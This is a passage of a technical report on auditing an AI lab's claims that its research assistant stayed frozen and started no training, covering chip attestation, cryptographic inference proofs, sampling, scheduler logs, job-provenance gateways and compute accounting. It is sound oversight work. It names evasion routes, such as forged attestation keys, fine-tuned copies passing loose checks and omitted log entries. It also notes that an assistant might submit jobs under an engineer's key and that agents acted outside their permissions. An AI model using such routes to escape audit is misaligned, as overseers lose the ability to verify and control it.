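The weak point of approximate fingerprints is their tolerance for small numerical differences. Cankaya found that moving between two major versions of NVIDIA's software changed a model's internal numbers by 1 to 5%. A tolerance wide enough to allow that would also allow changes to the weights with an equally small effect, which might include light fine-tuning. Before relying on these fingerprints, the auditor should make several lightly fine-tuned copies of the assistant on an isolated machine and test how many the method detects.

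### Attestation by the chip

Attestation can cover every output as the assistant produces it, whereas recomputation checks a sample afterwards. An attestation is a signed statement about what is running in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a computer that runs a program in isolation. Even someone who controls all the other software on the server can't read the program's memory or alter it unnoticed.

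The chain from the chip to an output could look like this.

1. The manufacturer gives each chip a secret key and signs a certificate for the matching public key.
2. When the server starts, the chip hashes its firmware, the built-in software that controls it. Each program then hashes the next one before starting it.
3. The inference program hashes the weight file, compares the result with the baseline record and stops if they differ.
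4. The program creates a signing key that never leaves the protected memory.
5. The auditor sends a random number. The chip signs a report containing this number, the hashes from step 2 and the public half of the new key. The random number proves that the report is fresh.
6. The program signs each output with the new key.

An auditor with the manufacturer's certificate can check the report and then the signature on any output, without access to the weights. The overhead is low, since the server runs ordinary inference with some encryption and a few signatures added.

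In step 3 of this chain, a program checks the weights, and the chip attests only to the program. The auditor therefore has to read the program's code to confirm that it compares the hashes and has no way to load an adapter or change the weights once they are in memory. The code is easier to check if the operator uses a short program written for the purpose.

NVIDIA has offered these protections since its H100 chip, and Microsoft's cloud service has rented out servers that use them since 2024. They are not available for every AI chip. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) notes that the method doesn't extend to TPUs or Trainium, the chips that Google and Amazon designed for their own data centres. An operator using those chips would need a different check.

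Song also objects that attestation only moves the auditor's trust to the chip maker. The auditor has to believe that the maker has kept its master keys secret, that its firmware has no serious flaws, and that the chip doesn't leak secrets through side channels, such as how long a calculation takes. Anyone who obtained a valid key could sign a false report that the recorded weights were running.

Physical access makes this more likely. Trusted execution environments mainly protect against people who control a server's software, but the operator of an AI assistant may also own the building, and can then open a server and attach equipment for as long as it likes. In 2025 academic researchers recovered attestation keys from Intel server processors with an inexpensive device inserted between the processor and its memory. With such a key, an unprotected computer can produce a report that looks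 genuine.

Attestation is still good evidence when the concern is only that a company might slant its reports, because forging it would take specialised work and probably several accomplices. It is much weaker evidence between rival states. The leading AI chip makers are American, so Chinese inspectors would have little reason to accept an American company's keys as proof of what an American laboratory was running.

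### Cryptographic proofs

The third method needs neither a trusted chip maker nor access to the weights. On 2 November 2026 Anthropic published FlashProve, a prototype that lets an operator commit to a model and then prove that a given response came from it. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) says that such proofs could help verify compliance with "AI pacing requirements". Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) reports that one proposed use is to support regulators who allow companies to serve only approved models. Verifying that an assistant stayed frozen would be a strict version of that use.

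Proofs of this kind treat inference as a long list of small arithmetic steps. The operator commits to the weights and to every intermediate result, and the proof system turns the claim that all the steps are correct into a claim that certain polynomials are equal. Two different polynomials of degree d can agree at no more than d points. If d is one million and the checker picks a point at random from 2⁶⁴ possibilities, a false claim has less than a one in ten trillion chance of passing one comparison. A few comparisons can therefore check billions of steps. The points come from a hash of the operator's own commitments, so the operator can't pick points that favor a false claim. Random masking keeps the proof from revealing the weights.

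Anthropic tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, a mixture-of-experts model from Meta with 400 billion weights, of which about 17 billion are active for each token. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* gives the main measurements. Committing to the weights takes about 39 minutes and covers roughly 16 million requests. One H100 then proves about 110 tokens per second. The proof for a request of 1,024 tokens is about 19 MB, and checking it takes about 17 seconds on 24 processor threads, or 21 seconds on one.

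On average, producing the proofs took about 72 times as much GPU time as ordinary inference, rising to about 94 times at the heaviest load. Infobae reports that, by Anthropic's account, an earlier system called VerInf needed 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens with the same model. FlashProve is more than 5,000 times faster, though the hardware may have been different.

An operator would need 70 to 95 times as many chips to prove everything its assistant writes, which is hardly practical, but proving a sample takes far less compute. Proving one request of 1,024 tokens takes about nine seconds on one H100, so 3,000 such proofs would take less than eight GPU-hours.

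The auditor must also link FlashProve's commitment to the baseline record, because the commitment is not simply a hash of the weight file. Ticong, in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*, warns customers to get the commitment from a trusted party and not only from the service they are checking. The auditor could supervise the 39-minute step on the first day, confirm that the program is reading the recorded weights, and add the resulting commitment to the record.

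#### The whole-number version

A proof needs exact arithmetic, so FlashProve's proofs cover a version of the model that computes only with whole numbers. Ticong reports that Anthropic compared this version with 192 stored replies from ordinary inference, and no reply matched the token it ranked highest at every position. The replies had not been tampered with; they differed because the two versions fairly often rank different tokens highest.

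Solberg reports that the whole-number version's top-ranked token differs from the 16-bit model's at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another. If the differences occurred independently at the lower rate, a 50-token reply would match throughout only 3% of the time, and a 100-token reply less than once in a thousand.

The operator could solve this by using the whole-number version as its assistant from the start and freezing that version. Otherwise, it could use FlashProve's looser policy, which accepts a reply if its tokens are close enough to the model's first choices. Ticong notes that passing this test does not establish how the text was generated. A lightly fine-tuned copy would probably write many replies that pass, so a pass is weak evidence that the model stayed frozen.

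FlashProve also handles at most 1,024 tokens, far less than a scientific paper, and does not cover random sampling of tokens. By default it checks only the first token after a given text, and the option that checks a whole reply uses the looser test. The proof hides the weights but not the model's architecture, and according to Infobae, Anthropic warns that the time taken to generate a proof might leak information about the weights.

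The auditor must also trust the program that checks the proofs. Anthropic's team wrote one checker in Lean, a language for machine-checked mathematics, and a much faster one in C++ for everyday use. The two agreed on every test proof, but Help Net Security notes that the team does not promise that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code all match. In a disputed case, the auditor could use the slower Lean checker. Errors in the program that generates the proofs are less worrying, because a sound checker would reject a false proof.

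#### Longer texts and partial proofs

Solberg's rival system, Sable, covers the whole reply, including the random picks and the decision to stop writing, and can handle up to 16,384 tokens. It proved 4,096 tokens from Qwen2.5-32B, an open model with about 32 billion weights, in 92.5 seconds on one GPU. Solberg puts the overhead at 41 to 50 times ordinary inference, but measures it against Sable's own inference program, so the figure is not directly comparable with Anthropic's. At public prices, a proof of 4,096 tokens costs about 6.4 cents, and 3,000 such proofs would cost less than $200.

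Sable's commitment is the root of a Merkle tree that anyone with the weights can recompute, which makes it easy to tie to the baseline record. But Sable does not hide the weights, and about 19,000 proofs would reveal them completely. An auditor who collected 3,000 proofs a quarter would have enough in about a year and a half. Sable is therefore best suited to assistants built on open models. The operator also has to serve an integer version of the model, whose top-ranked token matches the original's at 86.3% of positions.

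Another way to save work is to prove only random parts of each computation. Song mentions one such scheme, SLP, which takes less computation but still proves a whole-number version of the computation, and its prototype does not hide the weights. Song's own FlashProve-Next, which is independent of Anthropic despite the name, leaves ordinary inference unchanged. It records intermediate results and proves that randomly chosen pieces are correct to within rounding error.

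Under the default settings, however, the operator is not certain to fail even if almost half of the computation behind every reply is wrong. Lowering this threshold to a tenth makes the proof take about 6.6 times the resources, and an edit to a single grid of weights could still fall well below the threshold. Song is the sole author, and one of the main tests used a model with only 0.6 billion weights, so the results need independent confirmation.

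### How much a random sample can prove

Suppose that a share f of the assistant's outputs came from another model and the auditor checks n outputs chosen at random. Each check misses the substitution with probability 1 − f, so the probability of catching at least one substituted output is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

With 300 checks, the auditor has a 95% chance of catching a substitution that affects 1% of outputs. For a substitution that affects 0.1% of outputs, the same chance requires about 3,000 checks. In general, the number of checks needed for a 95% chance is about 3/f, where f is the fraction of outputs affected.

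| Share of outputs substituted | Checks for a 95% chance of detection | Checks for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 44 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 46,050 |

The number of checks needed hardly depends on the total number of outputs if that total is much larger than the sample, so auditing a large service takes little more work than auditing a small one. But sampling can only put an upper limit on the share of outputs that were substituted, not prove that there were none. If one output in a million came from another model, 3,000 checks would catch a substituted output only 0.3% of the time.

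The formula also assumes that the checks are independent, which they may not be. Cankaya calculates that 3,200 checks, for example 50 batches of 64 requests, would have a 96% chance of catching misreporting of 0.1% of records. But if the operator swapped the model on a server, every request in a batch would probably come from the substitute. The 3,200 checks would then amount to only 50 independent ones, with about a 5% chance of catching a swap that affected 0.1% of batches. The auditor should therefore take each request from a different batch, and spread the sample over different servers and times of day.

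The checks can also be wrong. If a method recognises a substituted output only half the time, the auditor needs about twice as many checks. If it wrongly rejects one honest output in a thousand, a sample of 3,000 will produce about three false alarms, and a dishonest operator could pass off a real violation as another false alarm. One advantage of exact recomputation is that it should produce almost no false alarms when the logs are complete.

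A small share of outputs can also matter most. Suppose the operator used an improved model for 50 of 100,000 requests, all difficult problems in experimental design. A random sample of 3,000 would catch this about 78% of the time. If the auditor could identify 2,000 requests of that kind, including those 50, a random sample of 120 from that group would catch it 95% of the time. It makes sense to check a random sample of everything, then sample more densely from the work where a better model would be most useful.

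Sampling the log cannot reveal outputs that the operator left out of it. The auditor can look for omissions by taking text or code that researchers say the assistant wrote and asking the operator for the matching log entries. If the researchers also hid some outputs, the auditor could find those only by capturing all the traffic that leaves the machines.

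## Finding training jobs in the logs and tracing who started them

The no-training claim covers every job on the operator's machines, whereas the freeze claim covers only one model. An auditor has to find the jobs that trained a model and then work out which were AI-launched, meaning the assistant started them directly or indirectly. The scheduler already records jobs for purposes such as dividing up costs and tracing faults, but its records weren't designed to show whether a person or an AI was responsible.

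### What the scheduler records

Slurm is a free scheduler that many research clusters use. SchedMD's *sacct*, the manual page for the command that displays Slurm's job records, lists more than a hundred fields. The most useful ones for an audit give the user, the times, the machines, the chips and the command that submitted the job. An invented record with ten of the fields might look like this:

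```
JobID|User|Account|Submit|Start|End|AllocTRES|NodeList|SubmitLine|State
48213|dkaur|interp|2026-11-03T02:14:07|2026-11-03T02:15:30|2026-11-03T02:46:42|cpu=96,gres/gpu=8,node=1|gpu118|sbatch --gpus=8 exp7.sh|COMPLETED
```

Job 48213 ran under an engineer's account, dkaur, for a project called interp. It started 83 seconds after submission and occupied eight chips on one server for 31 minutes and 12 seconds, which is 8 × 0.52 = 4.16 GPU-hours. The small fine-tuning run calculated earlier needed about as much compute, so the auditor can't dismiss the job as too small.

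The record doesn't show what the job did, because the command just ran a script called exp7.sh, which could contain anything. Slurm saves the script and the environment settings it ran with only if an administrator has switched on two options. Even then, the script is often just a few lines that call a larger program stored elsewhere. An operator that expects an audit should switch on both options on the first day and store a hash of the program with each job.

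The submission time, 2:14 in the morning, is only weak evidence that a program submitted the job, because engineers also leave work to run overnight.

Without any options, the display command shows only jobs since midnight on the local cluster, and an ordinary user sees only their own. If Slurm has restarted a job under the same number, only the latest run appears. The auditor therefore needs an administrator's view, with the options for all users, all clusters and duplicate records. SchedMD warns that the command shows a zero where the system failed to collect a measurement, so a job listed as writing nothing to disk may have written a great deal.

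Other operators use Kubernetes, which runs programs in containers (packages holding a program and everything it needs) across a cluster of machines. Its audit log covers requests to the server that controls the cluster. According to the Kubernetes documentation, administrators can use the log to find out what happened, when, who initiated it and from where. Each entry names the account that made the request. If that account was acting as another, *kube-apiserver Audit Configuration (v1)* defines a second field for the other account.

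The operator decides how much each log entry contains. According to Google Cloud's *Audit policy*, a policy file determines which events are logged and with what data. At the "Metadata" level, as *Kubernetes Audit Logs* explains, the entry leaves out the request body. When someone creates a job, the request body specifies the container and the number of chips. Without it, the auditor would see that somebody had created a job, but not what kind. The policy file belongs in the baseline record, so that nobody can lower the level of detail halfway through the period.

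The Kubernetes log also omits the processes inside containers, and no policy setting changes that. GoLinuxCloud's *Kubernetes Audit Logging with Policy Examples* points out that the entries describe only requests. If a container already has eight chips for running experiments, anyone with access to it, including the assistant, can start a training program there without making a new request. Slurm users can do much the same by reserving a server for a day of interactive work, because the record shows the reservation but not necessarily everything that ran during it.

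### When the user field names the wrong initiator

In the invented record, the user is dkaur. She may have typed the command herself, or the assistant may have typed it in her session with her permissions. Slurm would write the same line in both cases.

A job can also start other jobs. A program that prepares data might finish by submitting a training run, which would normally run under the same account. None of the fields SchedMD lists gives the number of the job that submitted the run, so the auditor can't trace the chain back from the accounting records alone.

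The first step is to give the assistant its own account and forbid it to use anyone else's. The user field then shows the assistant's name whenever it submits a job directly. This may be enough for a small, honest laboratory, but it does not identify the assistant when it starts a job indirectly. For example, if the assistant triggers an automatic testing system that submits the job, the user field shows the testing system's name.

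Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose records that would close this gap. They want AI companies to disclose how much of their compute goes into making models more capable, which is a broader aim than auditing one assistant. As a first step, each company would keep a database that accounts for all the compute it uses, in GPU-hours. Every entry would give the chip type, the time window and other details that depend on the kind of work.

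| Kind of work | Who the entry names | What the entry describes | Links to other entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and development | The job's owner | Code and datasets | The agent that started the job, and the workloads and agents that the job started |
| Internal inference | The access key used | Model, tokens and usually the transcript | The AI research jobs launched |
| External inference | The customer's key or login | Model, tokens and usually the transcript | None |
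| Monitoring | The owner | Model, tokens and usually the transcript | The workloads being monitored |

An agent here is an AI model that works through a task in many steps, using tools. The transcript is missing when the company has promised a customer not to keep the data.

The logs link each job both to what launched it and to the workloads it started. Suppose an engineer opens a session with the assistant, the assistant launches a data-preparation job, and that job launches a training run under the engineer's account. The auditor starts at the training run and finds the data-preparation job that lists it among the workloads it started. That job's entry records the assistant as the agent that launched it. The training run is therefore AI-launched, even though its user field lists the engineer and the assistant didn't submit it directly.

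Recording each link between a job and a session in both entries also helps expose omissions. If a job's entry names the assistant as its initiator, the entry for the assistant's session should list that job. If only one entry records the link, somebody has lost or removed part of the record. An operator could still leave out the link, but would have to do so in both entries.

These links suit the no-training claim well, though Dean and Larsen did not design them for a frozen assistant. The auditor can search the database for every training job and trace each one back to either a person or the assistant. The inference entries also record whether the output feeds into training. An operator could keep both of its promises and still use the assistant's answers to train a successor, and this field would show it.

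#### Why software has to record the links

Anthropic said in September 2026 that about 30,000 of its agents were running at once. If each agent launched one job a day and a person needed one minute to trace each job, the work would take 500 hours a day, or more than 60 people working full time. People would also have to remember which of several sessions had submitted which job. Recording where jobs came from is therefore only practical if software creates the record when each job starts.

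One way to trace who started a job is to put a gateway between the agents and the scheduler. Each session of the assistant receives its own temporary key. The gateway accepts only jobs submitted with a valid key, and jobs sent to the chips without one don't run. The gateway writes the session's identifier into the job's record and gives the job a new key derived from the session's key, so any jobs it launches can be traced to the same session. A person who submits a job gets a key marked as human.

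Slurm has several free-text fields that could hold the identifier. SystemComment looks most suitable because software add-ons typically fill it in and only an administrator can change it. For inference, NVIDIA's *ThunderAgent Program Scheduler* documents experimental software that handles requests by agent run (the whole loop of model turns and tool calls) instead of one at a time. NVIDIA built it for efficiency and warns that its format for describing the agent will change, but it shows that serving software can track which agent a request belongs to without anyone entering that information by hand.

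People's keys need protection too, because an assistant working on an engineer's laptop may be able to read her key and submit jobs as her. This would be much harder if she had to take a physical step, such as touching a security token, before her key could launch a job on more than a few chips.

#### Jobs that a person approves

Suppose the assistant writes a training script and an engineer clicks "approve". Under the earlier definition, the no-training claim is false if the click only allowed the assistant to submit the job, and true if the engineer submitted it herself. A single software setting may be the only difference between the two cases.

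A log can show who submitted a job, but it can give only some evidence of whether the approver seriously considered it. An engineer who approved 200 jobs in an hour spent an average of 18 seconds on each, which isn't long enough to understand a training script. An engineer who spent 40 minutes on one script and changed the dataset was clearly making decisions. The log should therefore record the author, approver and submitter separately, along with the review time and any edits.

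Auditors should report jobs started under a bulk approval as a separate total. For example, an engineer might approve a plan to "tune the settings of the test model", and the assistant might then launch 500 short training runs. Under the definition used here, all 500 count against the operator because the assistant started each one, even though the engineer approved the plan. Lawmakers could reasonably decide to count them differently, and a separate total leaves that choice to them.

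### Telling training from inference

Who started a job matters only if the job trained something. A job's name or declared purpose is weak evidence of that, but a training run uses a cluster's storage, network and chips differently from a typical inference service.

Storage writes are perhaps the clearest sign of a training job. A long training run regularly saves its state, called a checkpoint, so that a fault doesn't destroy weeks of work. For a model with 100 billion weights at two bytes each, the weights alone fill 200 GB, and the training program usually saves several times as much again so that it can resume where it left off. A server doing inference reads the weights once and then writes mostly text, so repeated writes of hundreds of gigabytes are hard to explain as anything but training.

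Network traffic is a second sign of training. In a large training run, each group of chips works through different examples, then all the groups combine their results to update the weights. This produces bursts of traffic across the whole job at regular intervals, often every few seconds. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) calls high-bandwidth communication between chips a key requirement for training the most advanced systems. Inference also needs fast links when a model is too big for one chip, but the heavy traffic usually stays within the small group of chips that holds one copy of the model.

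Training also tends to keep chip use steadily high while it runs, whereas the load on a public chatbot rises and falls with the time of day. This difference is less useful for a research assistant, because its users may queue thousands of questions to run overnight, making the load as steady as in training.

All these signs are weaker for the small jobs that matter most to the freeze claim. The half-hour job in the invented record used one server, so it would have sent no synchronised traffic between servers. If it trained an adapter, its only checkpoint might have been a file of a few hundred megabytes, no bigger than many ordinary research outputs.

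Software can weigh such signs together. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reports that classifiers have identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model architectures. They used cluster-wide power consumption and network traffic, along with chip and memory activity on each machine. The classifiers had to distinguish AI training from other computing work in general, which is probably easier than distinguishing it from inference with the same model on the same chips. Ansari also notes that nobody has systematically tested these classifiers against users who disguise their work.

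Even a classifier with 95% accuracy would give an auditor many false alarms. Suppose that 10 of 10,000 jobs in a quarter are undeclared training, and that the classifier misses 5% of these and wrongly flags 5% of the others. It would flag 9 or 10 of the undeclared training jobs and about 500 others, so only about one flag in 54 would be correct. The auditor could then inspect about 500 jobs instead of 10,000, but a flag alone would be a poor basis for an accusation.

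#### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning makes training even harder to distinguish from inference. A model attempts a task many times, a program or another model scores the attempts, called rollouts, and the training program adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The updated model then makes new attempts. Producing rollouts is inference, and it can take up most of the compute. If 80% of a run's GPU-hours go into rollouts, 80% of the run will look like inference, and an operator may record it that way in good faith. Dean and Larsen classify rollouts as internal inference.

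A legitimate experiment can look almost identical to a training job. A safety researcher might have the frozen assistant attempt 50,000 coding problems and score every answer to measure how often it cheats. The same work becomes reinforcement learning if another program uses the scores to change the weights. That program may run as a separate job on different machines, for a small part of the time.

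A reinforcement learning run differs most reliably from a frozen assistant in that it has to keep sending new weights to the servers that generate its attempts. A frozen assistant's servers need only the recorded weights, which they load when they start. An auditor can therefore look for servers that load new weights while in use, and for large transfers from any job to an inference server. The auditor can also recompute a sample of the attempts from the baseline weights, since the results would stop matching the originals after the first update.

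### Checking a declared job against its description

An audit will usually find some lawful training jobs, such as ones that produce small test models for safety research. The operator will have described each job, for example as "500 steps of training on dataset Y, starting from small model X". The auditor needs a way to check the description, because a job described this way could actually have been training the assistant's successor.

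Checking a signed training record takes the least effort. *AIBoMGen* (Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues, 2026) describes a platform that produces one automatically. Users upload a model, a dataset and the settings, and the platform does the training. It hashes all inputs and outputs, records the software environment, and signs the record. Users can't run their own code on the training machines, so they can't bypass or falsify the record without breaking into the platform.

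The tests were small, using simple TensorFlow models on a computer with one consumer graphics card. Making a record took about 0.4 seconds whether the training took 13 seconds or nearly four minutes, so it added 3% to the shortest jobs and less than 0.2% to the longest. The overhead should stay low for larger jobs, though hashing bigger files will take longer.

If the hash of a job's input model matches one in the assistant's baseline record, the job was fine-tuning the assistant. But a missing match proves less, because somebody could have altered the file slightly before uploading it.

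The platform works only if the people running it are honest, since whoever holds its signing key can sign a false record. An operator under audit should not hold that key. Vandendriessche and colleagues suggest that a government consumer protection agency could back such a service. Their platform also supports only pre-approved types of training, while safety research often requires new training methods. A laboratory might accept the restriction for routine jobs. If the rules required all training to run on the platform, any training job found elsewhere would be a violation, and the auditor would not have to argue about its purpose.

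#### Recomputing parts of a training run

A signed record doesn't show that the training computation was correct. Rerunning the whole job would show whether it was, but would double the computation. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes AFTune, a system that makes it possible to rerun small pieces instead. AFTune is designed for customers who pay a cloud company to fine-tune a model they aren't allowed to see, a position much like the auditor's.

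AFTune divides a training run into blocks, each covering a few of the model's layers for a few steps of training.

1. During training, the operator saves the numbers that pass between blocks, and sends the auditor a hash of each set.
2. After training has finished, the auditor picks some blocks at random.
3. A trusted execution environment on the operator's premises loads the saved numbers at the start of each chosen block and checks their hashes.
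4. It recomputes the block and compares the results with the saved numbers at the end, allowing for small rounding differences.

Each block's output is the next block's input, so an operator that falsified the run would have to include incorrect arithmetic in at least one block. It would have to choose which block before knowing what the auditor would check. The weights never leave the protected environment.

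Jin and colleagues tested AFTune on language models with 8 and 14 billion weights. Training took 11% to 36% longer, depending on the model and block size, and recomputing one block took between 21 seconds and about two minutes. Storage is the bigger burden. The saved numbers filled 131 to 304 GB for 2,048 training examples, so a job with 100,000 examples would need roughly 6 to 15 TB if storage grew in proportion.

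Sampling catches broad deception much more easily than narrow deception. For the smaller model, checking 5% of blocks would have a 99.3% chance of catching an operator that skipped half of the training steps. If the operator tampered with a tenth of the weights at a single step, checking half of the blocks would have only a 50% to 75% chance of catching it. The main worry for the no-training claim is that an operator trained an entirely different model from the one it described, which is broad deception that a fairly small sample should reveal. The result is still only as trustworthy as the protected environment, which is vulnerable to physical access, as described earlier.

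#### Proofs of training

Cryptographic proofs could in principle verify training as well as inference. Proofs that reveal neither the data nor the weights are called zero-knowledge proofs. Proving training is far more demanding because the proof has to cover every weight update over a huge number of steps. The existing system VeriLoRA takes about 250 seconds to prove a single step of adapter training for a model with 13 billion weights.

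In June 2026, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang proposed a lower-overhead design in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*. The operator would commit to its data, starting weights and training procedure in advance, and publish hashes of intermediate results during training. A device on the network would independently hash the messages passing between servers. The auditor could challenge any step, and the operator would have to rerun it and prove that the results fit both the commitments and the observed messages.

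Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that this would add about 2% to 10% to the cost of training a model with 405 billion weights. Most of that comes from making the chips' arithmetic exactly repeatable. The estimate excludes the cost of producing the proofs. Nobody has built the system yet. They estimate that a working prototype is about 36 months away, and they list 13 open problems.

The design also covers only the pretraining of dense models so far, not reinforcement learning or mixture-of-experts models. An operator that wanted to improve its assistant secretly would be much more likely to use reinforcement learning or light fine-tuning than to train a new model from scratch. For the next few years, auditors will probably have to rely on signed records and partial recomputation.

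### Protecting the log from later edits

This evidence is useful only if the job records haven't changed since the jobs ran. Ordinary scheduler records offer little protection against alteration, because administrators need to be able to correct them. SchedMD's *sacctmgr*, the manual page for Slurm's administration command, lists the parts of a job's record that the command can change. They include the free-text comments, where an operator might store the assistant's identifier, and the "trackable resources", a category that covers chips.

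Even an honest correction can remove evidence. Slurm sometimes loses track of a job and continues to list it as running. An administrator can repair such records with a built-in command, which sets the job's end time to its submission, eligibility or start time, whichever is latest. A job that ran for ten hours may then appear to have lasted no time. Slurm also keeps a list of transactions, which the auditor should request along with the job records.

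A hash chain makes later edits visible. The logging software computes a hash for each new entry from the entry itself and the hash before it:

hₙ = SHA-256(hₙ₋₁ ‖ entryₙ)

If someone changes entry 500, its hash changes, and so does every hash after it. But a chain that stays on the operator's machines can't prove that the log is unaltered, because a computer can recalculate a day's worth of hashes in less than a second. The operator therefore has to send the latest hash to the auditor at short intervals, perhaps every ten minutes. Once the auditor has a hash, nobody can alter an earlier entry without producing a mismatch.

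The hash alone lets the auditor detect an edit but not recover the original text, so an outside party also needs to hold a full copy. Job records can reveal a lot about a company's research, so the operator could encrypt the copy before sending it and leave the key with a third party, who would release it only for an audit.

The assistant must not be able to write to these logs, because in 2026 AI agents repeatedly acted outside the permissions their developers had set. The gateway should record the assistant's actions from outside, under an account the assistant cannot use. The auditor can treat the assistant's reports of its own actions as clues, but not as evidence that nothing else happened.

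#### False and missing entries

A hash chain preserves whatever the operator records, including a false entry such as a training run that an engineer labeled "evaluation". It will have no entry at all for a job that bypassed the scheduler because somebody logged in to a server directly. An honest operator can reduce the risk of missing jobs by blocking direct logins. If the operator may be dishonest, the auditor needs records that the operator and its staff could not have falsified or left incomplete.

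Storage records are useful because a training job generally has to save its result. A new 200 GB file with no matching job is strong evidence that the job logs are incomplete, and the file's creation time narrows the search for the missing job. The auditor can also hash the weight files on the operator's drives and compare the hashes with those of the files that declared jobs produced. These checks work best if another company provides the storage. If the operator runs it, at least the storage team would have to take part in the deception.

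If the operator rents its chips, the cloud provider bills it for their use and has its own reasons to count correctly. Ansari notes that cloud providers already collect data on chip-hours, chip type, power draw and network traffic, and rates this source as ready to use now. The auditor can ask the provider for the figures directly and compare them with the log. But the operator gets no such bill for chips it owns, and a single provider can't see what the operator rents from others.

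Network equipment counts the data passing through each connection. Regular bursts of traffic between 50 servers while the log lists them as idle would suggest that a job is missing from the log. An auditor who doubts the operator's equipment could check these counts against independent measurements of traffic and electricity.

Comparing the bill with the log reveals large omissions much more easily than small ones. A cluster of 5,000 chips has 10.8 million GPU-hours available in 90 days. If the operator deleted the invented job 48213, the bill and the log would differ by 4.16 GPU-hours, less than one part in two million, and ordinary metering errors would hide the difference. The adapter file the job left behind would be a better clue, if somebody looked for it before the operator deleted it too.

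## Reconciling the cluster's compute with its declared jobs

A job log can look complete even when entries are missing. The auditor can test it by compute accounting, which takes the form of a balance in GPU-hours:

unexplained compute = (chips × hours) − verified jobs − verified idle time

The auditor compares the unexplained compute with what a forbidden job would need. If the job takes 5,000 GPU-hours and only 3,000 are unexplained, it can't have run on that cluster during the period. If 50,000 are unexplained, the job could have run, but that isn't evidence that it did.

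Take a cluster of 10,000 chips over 30 days (720 hours), which has a capacity of 7.2 million GPU-hours. Suppose the auditor verifies jobs totalling 6,264,000 GPU-hours and idle time of 504,000:

7,200,000 − 6,264,000 − 504,000 = 432,000

So 6% of the month's compute is unexplained. That includes the hours of any logged job whose work nobody has checked, because the auditor subtracts only what they have verified.

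Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe this method as a way to check a treaty between states. Each data centre would keep a registry of what its chips did and let inspectors verify it. It would then have to show that too few chip-hours were left over for a violation, which in their case is a very large training run. Scher and Thiergart consider this last step difficult even for a run that large, with most ways of classifying a chip's work.

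The balance covers only the machines that the auditor knows about. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) treats hidden data centres and scattered collections of chips as a separate problem from accounting for known ones. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) likewise divides the audit of an AI company into confirming how it used the compute that auditors can observe and confirming that it has no other compute. According to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), the amount and allocation of compute are both things that inspectors could verify now or in the near future.

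Baker and colleagues limit their methods to projects that use thousands of chips for several months, partly to avoid intruding on smaller work. A secret update to a frozen assistant would be far below that scale.

### Counting chips of different kinds

An eight-chip server missing from the inventory could do 5,760 GPU-hours of work a month, and the balance would include none of it. The auditor will also miss 180,000 GPU-hours if 500 new chips start work on the 10th of the month but the inventory lists them only from the 25th.

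Anyone who estimates chip numbers from sales has the same difficulty on a larger scale, because they have to guess how long chips take to enter service. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* puts Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI's combined share of the world's AI compute at around 20% to 30% at the end of 2025, depending on the delay assumed. An auditor with access to the building can get a much more accurate figure by counting the servers.

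Many clusters also mix chips of different speeds. Dean and Larsen, whose logging scheme traces jobs back to the agents that launched them, propose converting all chips to a common unit such as "H100-equivalents" and publishing the conversion ratios. A wrong ratio can cause a large error. Suppose a cluster has 6,000 H100s and 4,000 newer chips, and the operator counts each newer chip as 2.5 H100s and declares a total of 16,000. If each newer chip does the work of three H100s in training, the true total is 18,000, an eighth more than declared.

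For a frozen assistant, the auditor can avoid most of this error by keeping a separate balance, in plain hours, for each type of chip. The auditor then needs the ratios only at the end, to work out how long a forbidden job would take on each type.

### Idle chips and wasteful jobs

Dean and Larsen count three kinds of idle compute: spare machines kept ready, machines that are down, and new racks that have not yet started work. In their example of a company's accounts, idle compute makes up 7% of the total. The 10,000-chip cluster above is also 7% idle, or 504,000 GPU-hours. If the auditor accepted the operator's idle figure without checking it, the room for hidden work would more than double, from 432,000 to 936,000 GPU-hours.

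The operator therefore needs evidence that chips reported as idle were actually idle. The operator can easily verify from an electricity meter that a rack's power was cut off. It is harder to verify that a spare machine was idle while switched on, but an idle machine draws much less power than one training a model.

Wasteful jobs cause a less obvious error. Suppose the log lists a declared job as using eight chips for ten hours, and the auditor reruns it and reproduces its outputs. If efficient software could have done the work in eight hours, the chips could have spent the other 16 GPU-hours on something else. The auditor should subtract the time the work needed, which may be less than the logged time.

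Estimating how long a declared job should take is an open research problem. Baker and colleagues want a method that takes a description of a job and a cluster and predicts the best achievable utilisation, meaning the share of the chips' theoretical speed that goes into useful work. It would also predict physical signs such as power use. Under their plan, physically secured chips would check samples of the declared work. The auditor would compare the total compute the declared jobs need with the total used, as estimated from power meters or similar sensors.

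This correction also counts against an honest operator with inefficient software. If a tenth of the logged job time in the example was ordinary waste, the remainder would rise by 626,400 GPU-hours to 1,058,400, or 14.7% of capacity. Inference makes the problem worse because a chip generating text often spends much of its time waiting for data from memory. The scheduler may count the chip as busy for the whole hour even though it has arithmetic capacity to spare.

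Better hardware could replace some of these estimates with measurements. Scher and Thiergart discuss flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEGs, in which a secure processor works alongside an AI chip inside a tamper-resistant enclosure. The processor could save snapshots of the chip's memory for an auditor to compare with the declared job. It could plausibly also issue signed usage receipts, perhaps every few minutes, recording how long the chip worked and how much arithmetic it did. The auditor would add up the receipts and treat any gap in a chip's series as unexplained time.

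Receipts would give a more reliable total, but the auditor would still have to find out what the work was. Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that engineers could probably design and test one kind of FlexHEG in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips.

### Publishing and auditing the accounts

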